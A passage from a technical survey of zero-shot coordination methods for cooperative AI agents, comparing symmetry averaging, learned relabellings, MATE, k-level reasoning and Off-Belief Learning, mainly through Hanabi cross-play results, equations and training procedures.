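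Each move requires one pass through the network for every relabelling in the group, so the computation grows in proportion to the group's size. The group grows much faster than the game. Five colours have 120 orderings, six have 720 and ten have about 3.6 million. The passes can run in parallel, but training a network this way still takes too much time and memory for large groups.

Muglich and colleagues therefore made two compromises for Hanabi. They used small groups, either the five rotations of the colours around a circle or those five and their five mirror images, and they averaged only when the agent played after training. During training, they either drew random relabellings from the same small group, as Other-Play does, or used an existing method unchanged.

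Agents that trained with ten relabellings and averaged over them in play scored 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for Other-Play agents trained on all 120. They lost all three lives in 19.7% of games, compared with 30.8% for the Other-Play agents. Network design may explain part of the difference, because the new agents all shared one design while the Other-Play agents had four, and Hu and colleagues had found that design strongly affects cross-play.

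Averaging the outputs of finished agents is a better test, because it compares the same agents with and without the change:

| Cross-play in Hanabi | SAD | IQL | Other-Play | Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 2.52 | 10.53 | 15.32 | 23.77 |
| Five relabellings | 3.61 | 13.57 | 16.07 | 23.77 |
| Ten relabellings | 3.61 | 13.62 | 16.48 | 23.89 |

Averaging leaves an equivariant policy unchanged, so the gain for Other-Play agents shows that their training had not made them fully equivariant. Muglich and colleagues report that the gains for SAD, IQL and Other-Play are highly significant. But Wolski and colleagues point out that pairing every seed with every other, the usual practice, violates the independence that standard error estimates assume. The true uncertainty may therefore be larger.

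SAD agents remained poor partners. If a policy behaves very differently under each relabelling, averaging over the relabellings gives close to random play, which is equivariant but nearly useless. Like Other-Play, averaging also cannot remove a convention that already treats all colours alike.

This method still requires knowledge of at least a subgroup of the symmetries, and enough computing power to run the network several times per move. Designers can add it to an existing agent without retraining it.

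### Learning which relabellings to use

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich and colleagues drop the requirement that a relabelling leave the game unchanged. The relabelling only has to turn every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. This looser definition covers all the exact symmetries and usually many more.

A small game shows the difference. Two players each choose action 0 or action 1. If both choose 0, they earn a point at once. If both choose 1, they earn the point one step later. Swapping the two actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not an exact symmetry of the game, but it is an expected return symmetry because both plans earn the same total. Independently trained agents have no reason to prefer either plan, and Other-Play with exact symmetries would pick one arbitrarily, as self-play does.

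The formal definition uses policies that occasionally try every action, with probabilities that depend on how good the action is:

$$\pi^i(a \mid \tau) = \frac{\exp(Q^i_\pi(\tau, a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q^i_\pi(\tau, a')/\alpha)}$$

$Q^i_\pi(\tau, a)$ is the average score that follows if player $i$ takes action $a$ after history $\tau$ and everyone then plays according to $\pi$. A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the choice more random. If $\Pi^\alpha_*$ is the set of policies of this kind with the highest self-play score, the expected return symmetries are

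$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*\}$$

The randomness keeps the definition from being too loose. If a policy never made bad moves, shuffling those moves would not change its score, so meaningless relabellings would qualify. Here, the policy makes bad moves with probabilities that depend on how bad they are, so shuffling them changes the policy.

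Nobody can list these relabellings for Hanabi, so each designer has to search for them:

1. Train six self-play policies from different seeds and freeze them.
2. Pick two of the game's 20 actions to swap, such as a colour hint and a rank hint. Train a small network that translates observations so that the frozen policies still score well despite the swap.
3. Repeat this for 64 randomly chosen swaps out of the 190 possible ones, and keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
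4. Search another 64 swaps, now also rewarding relabellings that combine well with those from the first search and that cancel out when applied twice. Keep the best 11.
5. Train five policies with Other-Play, using these 11 relabellings in place of the exact symmetries, and deploy the one with the highest score.

With $\theta$ for the weights of the translating network and $\Pi'$ for the frozen policies, the basic search in steps 2 and 3 maximizes

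$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi'}\, J(\phi_\theta(\pi))$$

Each network in the second search trains for 2.25 billion steps of play, so 64 swaps take 144 billion steps per designer before the final agents start training.

The learned relabellings are only approximate symmetries. Six policies not used in the search averaged 23.32 after one relabelling, close to the 24.04 that the training policies averaged without any. After three relabellings in a row, the average fell to 20.94, whereas exact symmetries would leave the score unchanged.

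They still helped far more than exact ones. The agents in this test used independent PPO, a standard method that directly adjusts action probabilities.

| Training in Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With Other-Play, 120 exact symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Each of the five agents in the last row searched for relabellings separately, so the score reflects any disagreement about which ones to use. The gain probably comes from swaps between different kinds of action, which can disrupt codes that shuffling colours leaves intact.

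The gain of 13 points probably overstates the advantage, because the baselines were weak. Other-Play had scored 15.32 with SAD, and 22.07 with SAD and the auxiliary task. Without using symmetries, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, got 15.45 from independent PPO alone, and 24.45 after they increased the reward for keeping its choices random during training.

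The results were less encouraging in OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which the players see different parts of the kitchen. Learned relabellings raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores almost closed, mainly because the agents became much worse at playing with the partners they had trained with.

The method also fails in Treutlein and colleagues' two-lever game, where players who match can either repeat their lever or switch. The search cannot find a one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations that turns the repeating plan into the switching plan, because none exists.

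Designers do not have to supply symmetries or know the game's rules, but they need an environment to train in, a set of good self-play policies and a very large amount of computation. Muglich and colleagues note that the search's success depends heavily on the policies it starts from, and that it is very sensitive to the network's initial weights. Two companies could easily differ on both. Wolski and colleagues tested only Other-Play across different versions of a program, so the effect of such differences on this method is unknown.

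### MATE: using the partner's attention

When agents must pick the same card out of five, Other-Play leaves them with no basis for choosing, and better relabellings do not help. Benintendi and colleagues introduced MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming) for such cases in October 2026.

Each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid showing how strongly it uses each part of the image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step as an extra layer of its own image. Other-Play relabels each agent's view differently, so during training the program translates the map into the receiver's labels before passing it on.

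An extra training loss teaches the agents to use the map. A detector marks the objects that matter for the task, such as cards or apples, and the program adds up how much attention each one gets. The loss pushes an agent's attention towards the objects its partner will attend to, with less weight on those it will attend to later.

In the card game, the agents have seven steps to converge before each makes a private choice. Other-Play agents matched no more often than the chance rate of one in five, even with their own training partners. MATE agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Removing any one part of the method brought cross-play back to chance. Without Other-Play, the agents matched perfectly, but only with their training partners. Without the additional loss, they could see each other's attention but did not learn to use it to coordinate.

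The advantage was also clear in a foraging game where two agents must reach the same apple to collect it. Agents trained with plain independent PPO scored 0.356 in self-play and 0.229 in cross-play, while MATE agents scored 0.460 and 0.446. In OvercookedV2, MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play and Other-Play scored 116.8, but the difference may be due to chance because the Other-Play score had a standard error of 10.9. The two agents' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how often attention could help.

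The Other-Play score in that game also shows how easily designers can miss a symmetry. An earlier study reported 47 for Other-Play in the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues attribute their higher score to centring each agent's view on the agent itself. With the original view, agents formed conventions around fixed positions in the kitchen, and swapping the ingredients did not disrupt these conventions.

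MATE needs known symmetries and, during training, an object detector. Partners must also produce attention maps, send them at every step and agree on which location each part of the map refers to. Designers would therefore have to agree on a communication channel as well as a learning rule, and an agent without that channel could not take part. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI agents and leave open whether it would work with people.

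## K-level reasoning, which builds agents in steps from a random player

In K-level reasoning, the designers agree to start from a player that picks legal moves at random. One agent learns the best response to that player, another learns the best response to the first agent, and so on for several levels. If each step has only one best response, designers who start from the same random player should all end up with the same agent. The method doesn't require a list of symmetries or a channel between the agents.

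### Levels of reasoning

K-level reasoning comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people play games. A standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33, and a level-2 player expects opponents to name 33 and names 22. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the equilibrium answer, zero, as the limit of infinitely many such steps. People often name a higher number, which suggests that they stop after a few steps.

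In a cooperative game, with $\pi_0$ for the random player, the level-$k$ agent is

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi, \pi_{k-1})$$

A cognitive hierarchy is a variant in which each agent prepares for a mix of all the levels below it:

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j\, J(\pi, \pi_j)$$

The weights $w_j$ give each level's share of the mix and usually follow a Poisson distribution.

A random player is a useful starting point because its moves have no hidden meaning. In Hanabi, it hints, plays and discards without regard to the cards, so its hints carry only grounded information (the literal facts about the cards). Hu and colleagues expected the level-1 agent to learn to play from these facts alone. The level-2 agent then has a partner that acts on hints, so it can learn to give useful ones. From level 3 upwards, agents have partners that hint for a reason, which they can learn to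 infer. The random player also treats all five colours alike, so the level-1 agent has no reason to favour any of them.

Cui and colleagues argue that in principle the random player alone determines which policy the hierarchy reaches. This holds only if every best response is unique. For example, suppose two players score only when they pull the same lever, and one lever is worth 1 point and the other 0.9. A random partner pulls each lever half the time, so the full-point lever earns 0.5 on average and the other earns 0.45. Level 1 therefore pulls the full-point lever in every run, and all later levels do the same.

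In the ten-lever game, each of the nine full-point levers earns 0.1 on average with a random partner, and the odd lever earns 0.09. Level 1 therefore picks arbitrarily among the nine. Level 2 and every later level copy that choice, so separate runs end up as incompatible as self-play runs.

### The first attempts in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of hierarchy in the work that led to Other-Play, because both had produced humanlike decisions in other settings and seemed likely to discourage arbitrary conventions. They first had to change the training reward. A team with a random partner inevitably loses its three lives, and under Hanabi's published rules it would then score zero however well the agent played. Hu and colleagues therefore let the agents keep the points they had scored before the team lost its last life.

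Neither hierarchy worked. The cognitive hierarchy had five levels, and its best cross-play score was 2.48. K-level reasoning had ten levels and reached 6.87 at level 9, but from level 5 onwards its cross-play score alternated between 6 to 7 at odd levels and about 2 at even levels. Five levels of the cognitive hierarchy took several days to train, while Other-Play took less than one.

K-level reasoning can work much better in Hanabi than the lever game suggests. Hu and colleagues found its earlier failure in Hanabi unsurprising in hindsight, because these methods also fail in the lever game. But in 2021, Cui and colleagues again trained one level at a time and scored 17.17 in cross-play at level 5, compared with 6.14 in the earlier attempt. They credit modern engineering practice for results like this but don't say which changes mattered. Ties probably do less damage in Hanabi because a level-1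 agent can tell from the rules which cards are safe to play, whereas nothing in the lever game distinguishes the nine full-point levers.

### Training all levels at once

The main change that Cui and colleagues made was to train the levels simultaneously. Each level has its own machine, and a central server stores the latest version of every agent:

1. The server creates five untrained networks, one for each level above the random player.
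2. Each machine downloads its own level's network and the network one level below. The level-1 machine uses the random player as its partner.
3. The machine runs 6,400 games in parallel between the two and adjusts its own network towards a best response. It uses a form of Q-learning.
4. After every 50 updates, the machine uploads its network and downloads the current version of its partner.
5. All five levels stop after 24 hours.

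In the sequential version, level 1 trains for 24 hours and then stays fixed while level 2 trains for 24 hours, and so on.

Cui and colleagues also trained a sixth agent alongside the other five. It learns a best response to the whole hierarchy, and it is the one they deploy. They call the full method synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response, or SyKLRBR. For a hierarchy of five levels, the sixth agent is

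$$\pi_{BR} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{j=0}^{5} w_j\, J(\pi, \pi_j), \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{(5-j)!}$$

With these weights, the agent plays about 37% of its games with level 5, 37% with level 4, 18% with level 3 and 6% with level 2. The rest are with level 1 and the random player. Because its partners vary, the agent can score better by working out during the game what kind of partner it has.

### Results with other agents

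Cui and colleagues trained each version with five seeds and measured cross-play in two-player Hanabi. They also built three partners from outside the hierarchy:

- **Rank Bot** is an agent trained with Other-Play. It almost always names a card's rank to tell its partner to play it.
- **Color Bot** does the same with colours. Such an agent seldom emerges by itself, so Cui and colleagues paid it an extra 0.25 points per colour hint during early training, then removed the bonus and trained it for another 24 hours.
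- **Clone Bot** imitates people. Cui and colleagues fitted it to 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena, training it to predict each player's next move.

| Training method | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| K-level, sequential | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| K-level, synchronous | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
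| Cognitive hierarchy, synchronous | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

Training the levels together raised the cross-play score by five points, and the sixth agent added just over one more. The sixth agent also raised scores with Rank Bot and Clone Bot, but its gain with Color Bot was smaller than the margin of error.

The cognitive hierarchy did worse with every partner than synchronous k-level reasoning did. Even top-level agents trained mostly with partners from the lowest levels, whose hints are unreliable. Cui and colleagues suspect this also left agents with less reason to give hints of their own.

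Other-Play and synchronous k-level reasoning had almost the same cross-play score, but the k-level agents scored nearly twice as much with Clone Bot and four times as much with Color Bot. The Other-Play agents had learned to signal that a card should be played by hinting its rank, so they agreed with one another but failed with a partner that signalled by colour.

SyKLRBR still scored almost seven points less with Clone Bot than in cross-play. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can be brittle with unfamiliar bots, and they did not test the agents with people. Off-Belief Learning, the subject of the next section, scored slightly higher than SyKLRBR in cross-play (23.76) and slightly lower with Clone Bot (16.00).

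### Why a changing partner helps

Sequentially trained agents learned the habits of one partner. At level 5, they scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent they had trained with but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. Synchronously trained agents scored 23.47 and 23.16, respectively.

Lost games show the same problem. The sequential and synchronous agents each lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with their own level-4 partners. With level-4 partners from other runs, the sequential agents lost 19.8% of games and the synchronous agents 0.6%. The margin of error on the 19.8% is 18 percentage points, so a few very bad pairings may have caused many of those losses.

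Cui and colleagues also examined the moves that ended these games. A player in Hanabi can always hint or discard instead of risking the last life. Yet in more than 90% of cases, the agent's network had assigned a positive value to the play that ended the game and negative values to the safe moves. Cui and colleagues take these senseless estimates as a sign that the agent was in a situation it had not encountered in training.

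Their explanation for the difference is that a partner still in training behaves less predictably over time than a finished one. An untrained network values all moves about equally, so its choices are close to random. As training goes on, the choices become more definite. An agent that trains alongside this partner meets all of its versions, and together they are at least as random as they are on average individually:

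$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^{t}\right)\ \geq\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi^{t})$$

Here $\pi^t$ is the partner's policy at training step $t$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the partner's choices are. Suppose one version of a partner always hints in a given situation and another version always discards. Each version is perfectly predictable, but an agent that trains with both cannot know which move will come.

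Training with a partner whose habits keep changing has two benefits. The agent meets a wider range of situations, so a new partner is less likely to lead it into an unfamiliar one. The agent can also infer less about its partner's intentions from the partner's moves, because the same move meant different things at different times. This prevents a private code from forming, and the agent has to rely more on grounded information.

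To check the claim about information, Cui and colleagues trained a network to infer hidden information from the moves of level-1 agents. Its error was 1.58 when the moves came from the finished agent and 1.70 when they came from ten versions saved during training. A changing partner's moves therefore revealed less, although part of the difference may be because early versions play badly. A more direct test would be to train a sequential hierarchy with saved versions of each level instead of only the finished one, which should bring most of the same gain if the explanation is right.

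Later results fit this explanation. Forkel and colleagues reached their cross-play score of 24.45 by adding randomness to ordinary self-play, without a hierarchy of levels. Randomness in the training partner may therefore matter more than the levels.

### Computing time and what designers must agree on

Synchronous training finishes sooner but uses the same amount of computing. Five levels take 120 machine-hours whether they train in sequence on one machine for five days or together on five machines for one day. The sixth agent in SyKLRBR brings the total to 144 machine-hours. Each machine had 30 processor cores and two GPUs, so one complete run took about 288 GPU-hours. A designer needs only one run, since the five seeds served to measure cross-play.

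In their comparison of methods, Cui and colleagues list symmetries as a requirement of Other-Play and simulator access as a requirement of Off-Belief Learning, but list no requirements for their own method. K-level reasoning needs neither of these, nor a pool of existing partners, but the agents' designers must still agree on more than which method to use.

Independently trained agents need to start from the same random player. That player chooses each legal move with equal probability, so its behavior depends on which moves the game's description lists. K-level reasoning therefore relies from its first step on common knowledge of the game, which Anwar and colleagues call unrealistic.

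The random player must also sometimes help its partner earn a reward. In Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged only 0.03 points with the random player when lost games counted as zero, but this was enough to build the higher levels on. Level 1 would have nothing to learn in a task where a random partner never contributes to a reward, such as one that requires a long sequence of correct moves from both players.

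The theory also doesn't determine how many levels to train. Cui and colleagues stopped at five, although scores were still rising. Between levels 4 and 5 of the synchronous hierarchy, cross-play rose from 21.05 to 22.14 and the score with Clone Bot from 14.09 to 15.86. Pairing agents one level apart doesn't always lower scores. Level-5 agents did better with another run's level 4 (23.16) than with another run's level 5 (22.14), because they were trained to play with level 4. At lower levels, the mismatch does lower scores. Level-2 agents scored 15.67 with another run's level 2 but 9.81 with another run's level 1.

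With synchronous training, the result can also depend on the training schedule, including how long training lasts and how often the machines exchange networks. This is because each level learns from every version of its partner that it meets. In the original argument, the result depended only on the random player. The five runs differed only in their seeds, so they did not test how well agents trained on different schedules would cooperate.

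### Later work

Cui and colleagues left open the problem that a level-5 agent trains with level 4 but meets another level 5 in cross-play, which may lead it into unfamiliar situations. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) addressed this for Off-Belief Learning, which also builds its agents in levels. They trained all levels at once, again exchanging networks every 50 steps, and let each level practise with the levels directly above and below it. Together with a similar change to how agents infer hidden cards, this raised the cross-play score at level 5 from 23.99 to 24.30. Synchronous training therefore carried over to Off-Belief Learning, but that method needs simulator access.

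*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies k-level reasoning to larger environments, including battles in the video game StarCraft II and simulated robots in which separate agents control different parts. When an agent updates its policy, it takes into account how the others are about to update theirs, and it can repeat this reasoning several times. The method is meant to help agents that train together coordinate sooner, so the paper doesn't test whether they can cooperate with agents they haven't trained with.

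*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compared SyKLRBR with its own method in two small games, using three seeds. In one game, the players repeatedly try to choose the same action, and in the other, they try to meet at the same landmark. The researchers replaced the random player with agents that each follow a fixed convention, and used only two levels. They measured each score as a percentage of the best possible score with that partner.

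When all conventions gave the same reward, SyKLRBR did about as well as the new method. When some actions in the matching game gave higher rewards than others, SyKLRBR reached 41.67% with partners that stuck to one convention and 59.06% with partners that could switch, compared with 59.69% and 75.23% for the new method. The new method trains with partners that can each use only some of the conventions, so it learns to test whether a partner can be led to a better one. SyKLRBR more often settled for the first convention that worked.

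The order reversed when agents played with copies of themselves. In the same game, SyKLRBR reached 91.65% and the new method 60.36%. This pairing is closer to the zero-shot task, though playing with copies from a single run is an easier test than cross-play. Because Sriraman and colleagues removed the random player, their results provide little evidence of how well a hierarchy that starts from a random player would do outside Hanabi.

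## Off-Belief Learning, which stops agents reading meaning into past moves

A level-1 agent in k-level reasoning reads no hidden meaning into its random partner's past moves, but it also cannot count on that partner's help later. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train agents to interpret every past move as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually a random player, had made it. The agents also assume that all players will follow $\pi_1$, the policy they are learning, from now on.

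### The value equation

A player choosing a move knows only its own history $\tau^i$, which is what it has seen and done. Many full histories $\tau$, which include the hidden cards, could lie behind it, and how likely each one is depends on how the partner has been choosing its moves. Off-Belief Learning (OBL) works out these probabilities, called the belief $B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$, as if all earlier moves had come from $\pi_0$. The value of an action $a$ is then

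$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state under the full history $\tau$, and $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $\tau'$ is the history extended by that step. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the average reward still to come if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The old policy affects only the weights on the possible histories, while $\pi_1$ affects only later play.

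The agent then chooses better actions more often, with a temperature $\alpha$ that sets how random the choice is:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/\alpha)}$$

In self-play, one policy fills both roles. If it happens to hint red when the partner's newest card is playable, it learns to play the newest card after a red hint, which in turn reinforces the hint. OBL prevents this loop because its belief depends only on $\pi_0$, regardless of the policy the players actually follow.

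### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. She can signal to him by turning a light on or leaving it off, which does not affect the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can either guess the pet, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and earn 0.5.

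Players with an agreed light code earn 10. Without one, OBL solves the game from the end:

- **Bob sees only the light.** He treats Alice's signal as random, so a cat and a dog remain equally likely. Guessing is worth $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-10) = 0$, so he stops for 0.5.
- **Bob sees the pet.** He guesses correctly and earns 10.
- **Alice chooses.** She expects Bob to play as above, so the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth $10 - 5 = 5$. She removes the barrier.

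Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with each method and let every Alice play with every Bob. The self-play agents had all learned light codes. They earned 10 in about half the pairings and lost 10 in the others. The OBL agents earned 5 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. Level-1 agents from a cognitive hierarchy ended the game, because a random Bob may guess wrong even when he can see the pet. Higher-level agents went straight to incompatible light codes.

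Other-Play also solves this game, because swapping the cat and the dog is a symmetry. Forkel and colleagues calculate that under Other-Play's objective, using the light as a code for the pet earns 0 on average, so revealing the pet is better. OBL also learns to reveal the pet, but doesn't need a list of symmetries. Hayler and colleagues later used the game to test language models.

OBL training removes a light code even if Alice starts with one. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains this with a similar game about a red or blue card. Suppose Alice starts by sending 1 for blue and 2 for red. Bob still acts as if she had picked the number at random, so her messages don't help him, and she learns to pay to show him the card instead.

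### Why only grounded information remains

Bayes' rule shows how $\pi_0$ enters the belief:

$$B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau^{-i}_t)}{\sum_{\tilde\tau} P(\tilde\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tilde\tau)\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tilde\tau^{-i}_t)}$$

$P(\tau)$ covers chance, such as the deal of the cards. $P(o^i_t \mid \tau)$ is the probability of the player's observation at step $t$, given the full history. The last factor is the probability that a partner with history $\tau^{-i}_t$ would choose the move it made.

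If $\pi_0$ does not depend on observations, the last factor is the same for every possible history and cancels out. This removes any inference about why the partner gave a hint, but the belief still reflects what the agent observed. After a hint that a card is green, any history in which the card is red has probability zero, whoever gave the hint.

The cancellation works for any $\pi_0$ that ignores private information, so all such starting policies lead to the same level-1 policy. In k-level reasoning, by contrast, the choice of starting player can change the result. Hu and colleagues still use a random player, because they need varied games to train the belief model described below.

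In Hanabi, the cancellation is not quite exact. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents interpret hints, describes a random player's moves as carrying almost no information beyond their literal content. Judging from the game's rules, the remainder probably arises because a random player picks among the legal moves, and a hand with fewer colours and ranks allows fewer hints, which makes each legal hint slightly more likely.

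Agents that ignore their partner's reasons still learn to communicate. A level-1 agent expects its partner to act sensibly on facts, so it learns to supply useful facts, as Alice does when she removes the barrier. Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy, the best way to play using only grounded information.

### Why the solution is unique

Hu and colleagues prove that OBL has exactly one solution for a given $\pi_0$ and temperature above zero. The proof works backwards from the last move, which is possible because the game has a limited length and a player's history grows with every move, so no history can recur. At the last move, an action's value depends only on the reward and the belief from $\pi_0$, which are both fixed. These values determine the action probabilities at the last move, which determine the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Equally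 good actions get equal probabilities, so ties don't create extra solutions.

The same argument fails for self-play, because the value of the last move there also depends on what the partner's earlier moves meant, and training hasn't settled that yet.

The proof requires players to take turns. If two players must choose the same lever at the same moment, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so OBL is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues avoid this by putting the two choices in order and hiding the first from the second player, who then treats it as random. They note that the order can affect the resulting policy.

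Off-belief learning's unique solution can still be a poor one. In the ten-lever game, the second player assumes the first chooses at random, so at a low temperature it chooses evenly among the nine full-point levers. The first player expects this and does the same, so the two rarely pick the same lever, and adding levels of off-belief learning doesn't help.

### Adding inference one level at a time

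Good Hanabi players do draw inferences from each other's moves. To allow this, Hu and colleagues use the level-1 policy as the new $\pi_0$ to train a level-2 policy, then repeat the process. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a sensible, literal-minded partner had made them. If that partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

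Conventions in Hanabi develop from habits that have a reason. When a level-1 agent wants its partner to play a card, it hints either the colour or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card it knows is playable. The order of the hints so reveals something about the card. Level 2 learns to use this information, and later levels build on it. Since every designer starts from the same level 1, their agents should arrive at the same conventions.

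Each level also plays at least about as well as the one before. With $t_{max}$ for the longest possible game and $e \approx 2.718$, Hu and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_1) \geq J(\pi_0) - t_{max}\,\alpha/e$$

The subtracted term is the most the agent can lose through randomness in its choices, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. If the policy eventually stops changing from one level to the next, no player can gain more than this amount by deviating from the final policy.

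OBL's levels are also more capable than those of a cognitive hierarchy. In a turn-based game with no hidden information, OBL finds the best policy at level 1. A cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves, because each level is optimized for a weaker partner.

Uniqueness is harder to achieve in practice. In the Cat and Dog game, OBL agents from different runs began to diverge at higher levels. A level-1 Alice almost always removes the barrier, so the next level is trained on very few examples of her using the light, and chance patterns in those few can become a code. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularization (penalties that keep a network from fitting noise).

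### The fictitious transition

For a small game, a program can calculate every belief and value exactly. Hanabi has far too many histories for this, so Hu and colleagues train two networks. One is a belief model that predicts a player's own hand, card by card from oldest to newest, after watching $\pi_0$ play. The other learns the values of actions. At each turn of a training game:

1. The acting player chooses a move $a_t$ in the real game.
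2. The belief model draws a hand that the player might be holding if $\pi_0$ had made all the earlier moves.
3. The program sets a copy of the game to the state with this imagined hand and makes the same move there.
4. The partner replies in the copy according to its current policy, so play returns to the first player.
5. The program trains the value network towards the result in the copy, while the real game continues with the real cards.

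With a prime for anything that happens in the copy, the target for the value of $a_t$ is

$$r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'_{t+2})$$

The terms are the rewards from the two moves and the estimated value of the best next move. Hu and colleagues call the step through the copy a fictitious transition. It prevents private codes because the imagined hand doesn't depend on what the partner meant. Even if a red hint in the real game secretly marks the newest card as playable, that card is no more likely to be playable in the copy than the literal facts imply.

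Giving an ordinary agent the grounded belief as an extra input would not have this effect. Hu and colleagues point out that such agents would still be rewarded for developing conventions, and the extra input would lose its meaning.

OBL therefore requires simulator access, meaning that the program must be able to set the game to a state it chooses and continue from there. This is easy in a card game, where the program only has to exchange some cards, but a designer who can train only on a physical robot or a live system cannot do it.

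Choosing which hidden state to reset a simulator to can be harder than resetting it. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) calls resetting a basic function of simulators but notes that sampling hidden states with exactly the right probabilities can take a lot of computation. One exact method runs the simulator from the start and discards every run that does not match the player's observations, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the length of the game.

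### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained four levels with five seeds each. They tested these agents in the two-player game with the three partners from the k-level section: Rank Bot and Color Bot, which signal playable cards by rank or colour, and Clone Bot, which imitates people.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
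| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 of 25 points in Hanabi, which shows how far a team can get without conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about another 28%, they knew only the rank, but Hu and colleagues found that those cards were usually safe to play in any colour they could still be. Late in the game, the agents risked spare lives on cards they knew nothing about, and stopped once they were down to one life.

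The scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners are almost equal at every level, as expected from the uniqueness result. At level 4, the cross-play score is two points higher than Other-Play's. The Other-Play agents did better only with Rank Bot, which was one of the five Other-Play agents.

More levels did not help with every partner. From level 2 to level 4, the score with Color Bot rose by three points, while the score with Rank Bot fell by 1.5. The conventions OBL builds up evidently suit partners that signal by colour. Each designer can reproduce these conventions, but a partner trained another way may not share them.

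With Clone Bot, OBL level 4 scored 16.76, about twice Other-Play's score but well below the 21.01 that Clone Bot averages with a copy of itself. In the k-level comparison by Cui and colleagues, OBL scored 16.00 with Clone Bot. Hu and colleagues trained their Clone Bot on about 32,000 more games, which may explain the difference. The best k-level agent's score lies between these two OBL scores, so it is unclear which method works better with humanlike partners. Meta AI reports that many Hanabi players found OBL agents more intuitive than earlier ones, but gives no scores from games with people.

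The advantage over Other-Play was larger with three players, each from a separate training run. Level 4 scored 23.02 and Other-Play 17.36.

The theory implies that two companies that write their own programs should get compatible agents if they agree on $\pi_0$, the temperature and the number of levels. Hu and colleagues tested only different seeds of one program. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether their result for different versions of Other-Play also holds for OBL. Forkel and colleagues wrote a new version of OBL with a different learning algorithm, and its agents scored 24.30 in cross-play at level 6. They paired these agents only with one another, so the result shows that others can reproduce the method, but not that the new agents would cooperate with those from Hu and colleagues' program.

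### Off-Team Learning

The belief model is a weak point because it learns from one policy's games and is then applied to another's. At level 1 it learns from a random player, which scores close to zero, but the agents it helps to train reach about 20 points. Their games contain long, successful sequences of play that are missing from the model's training data, and its predictions for these can be badly wrong.

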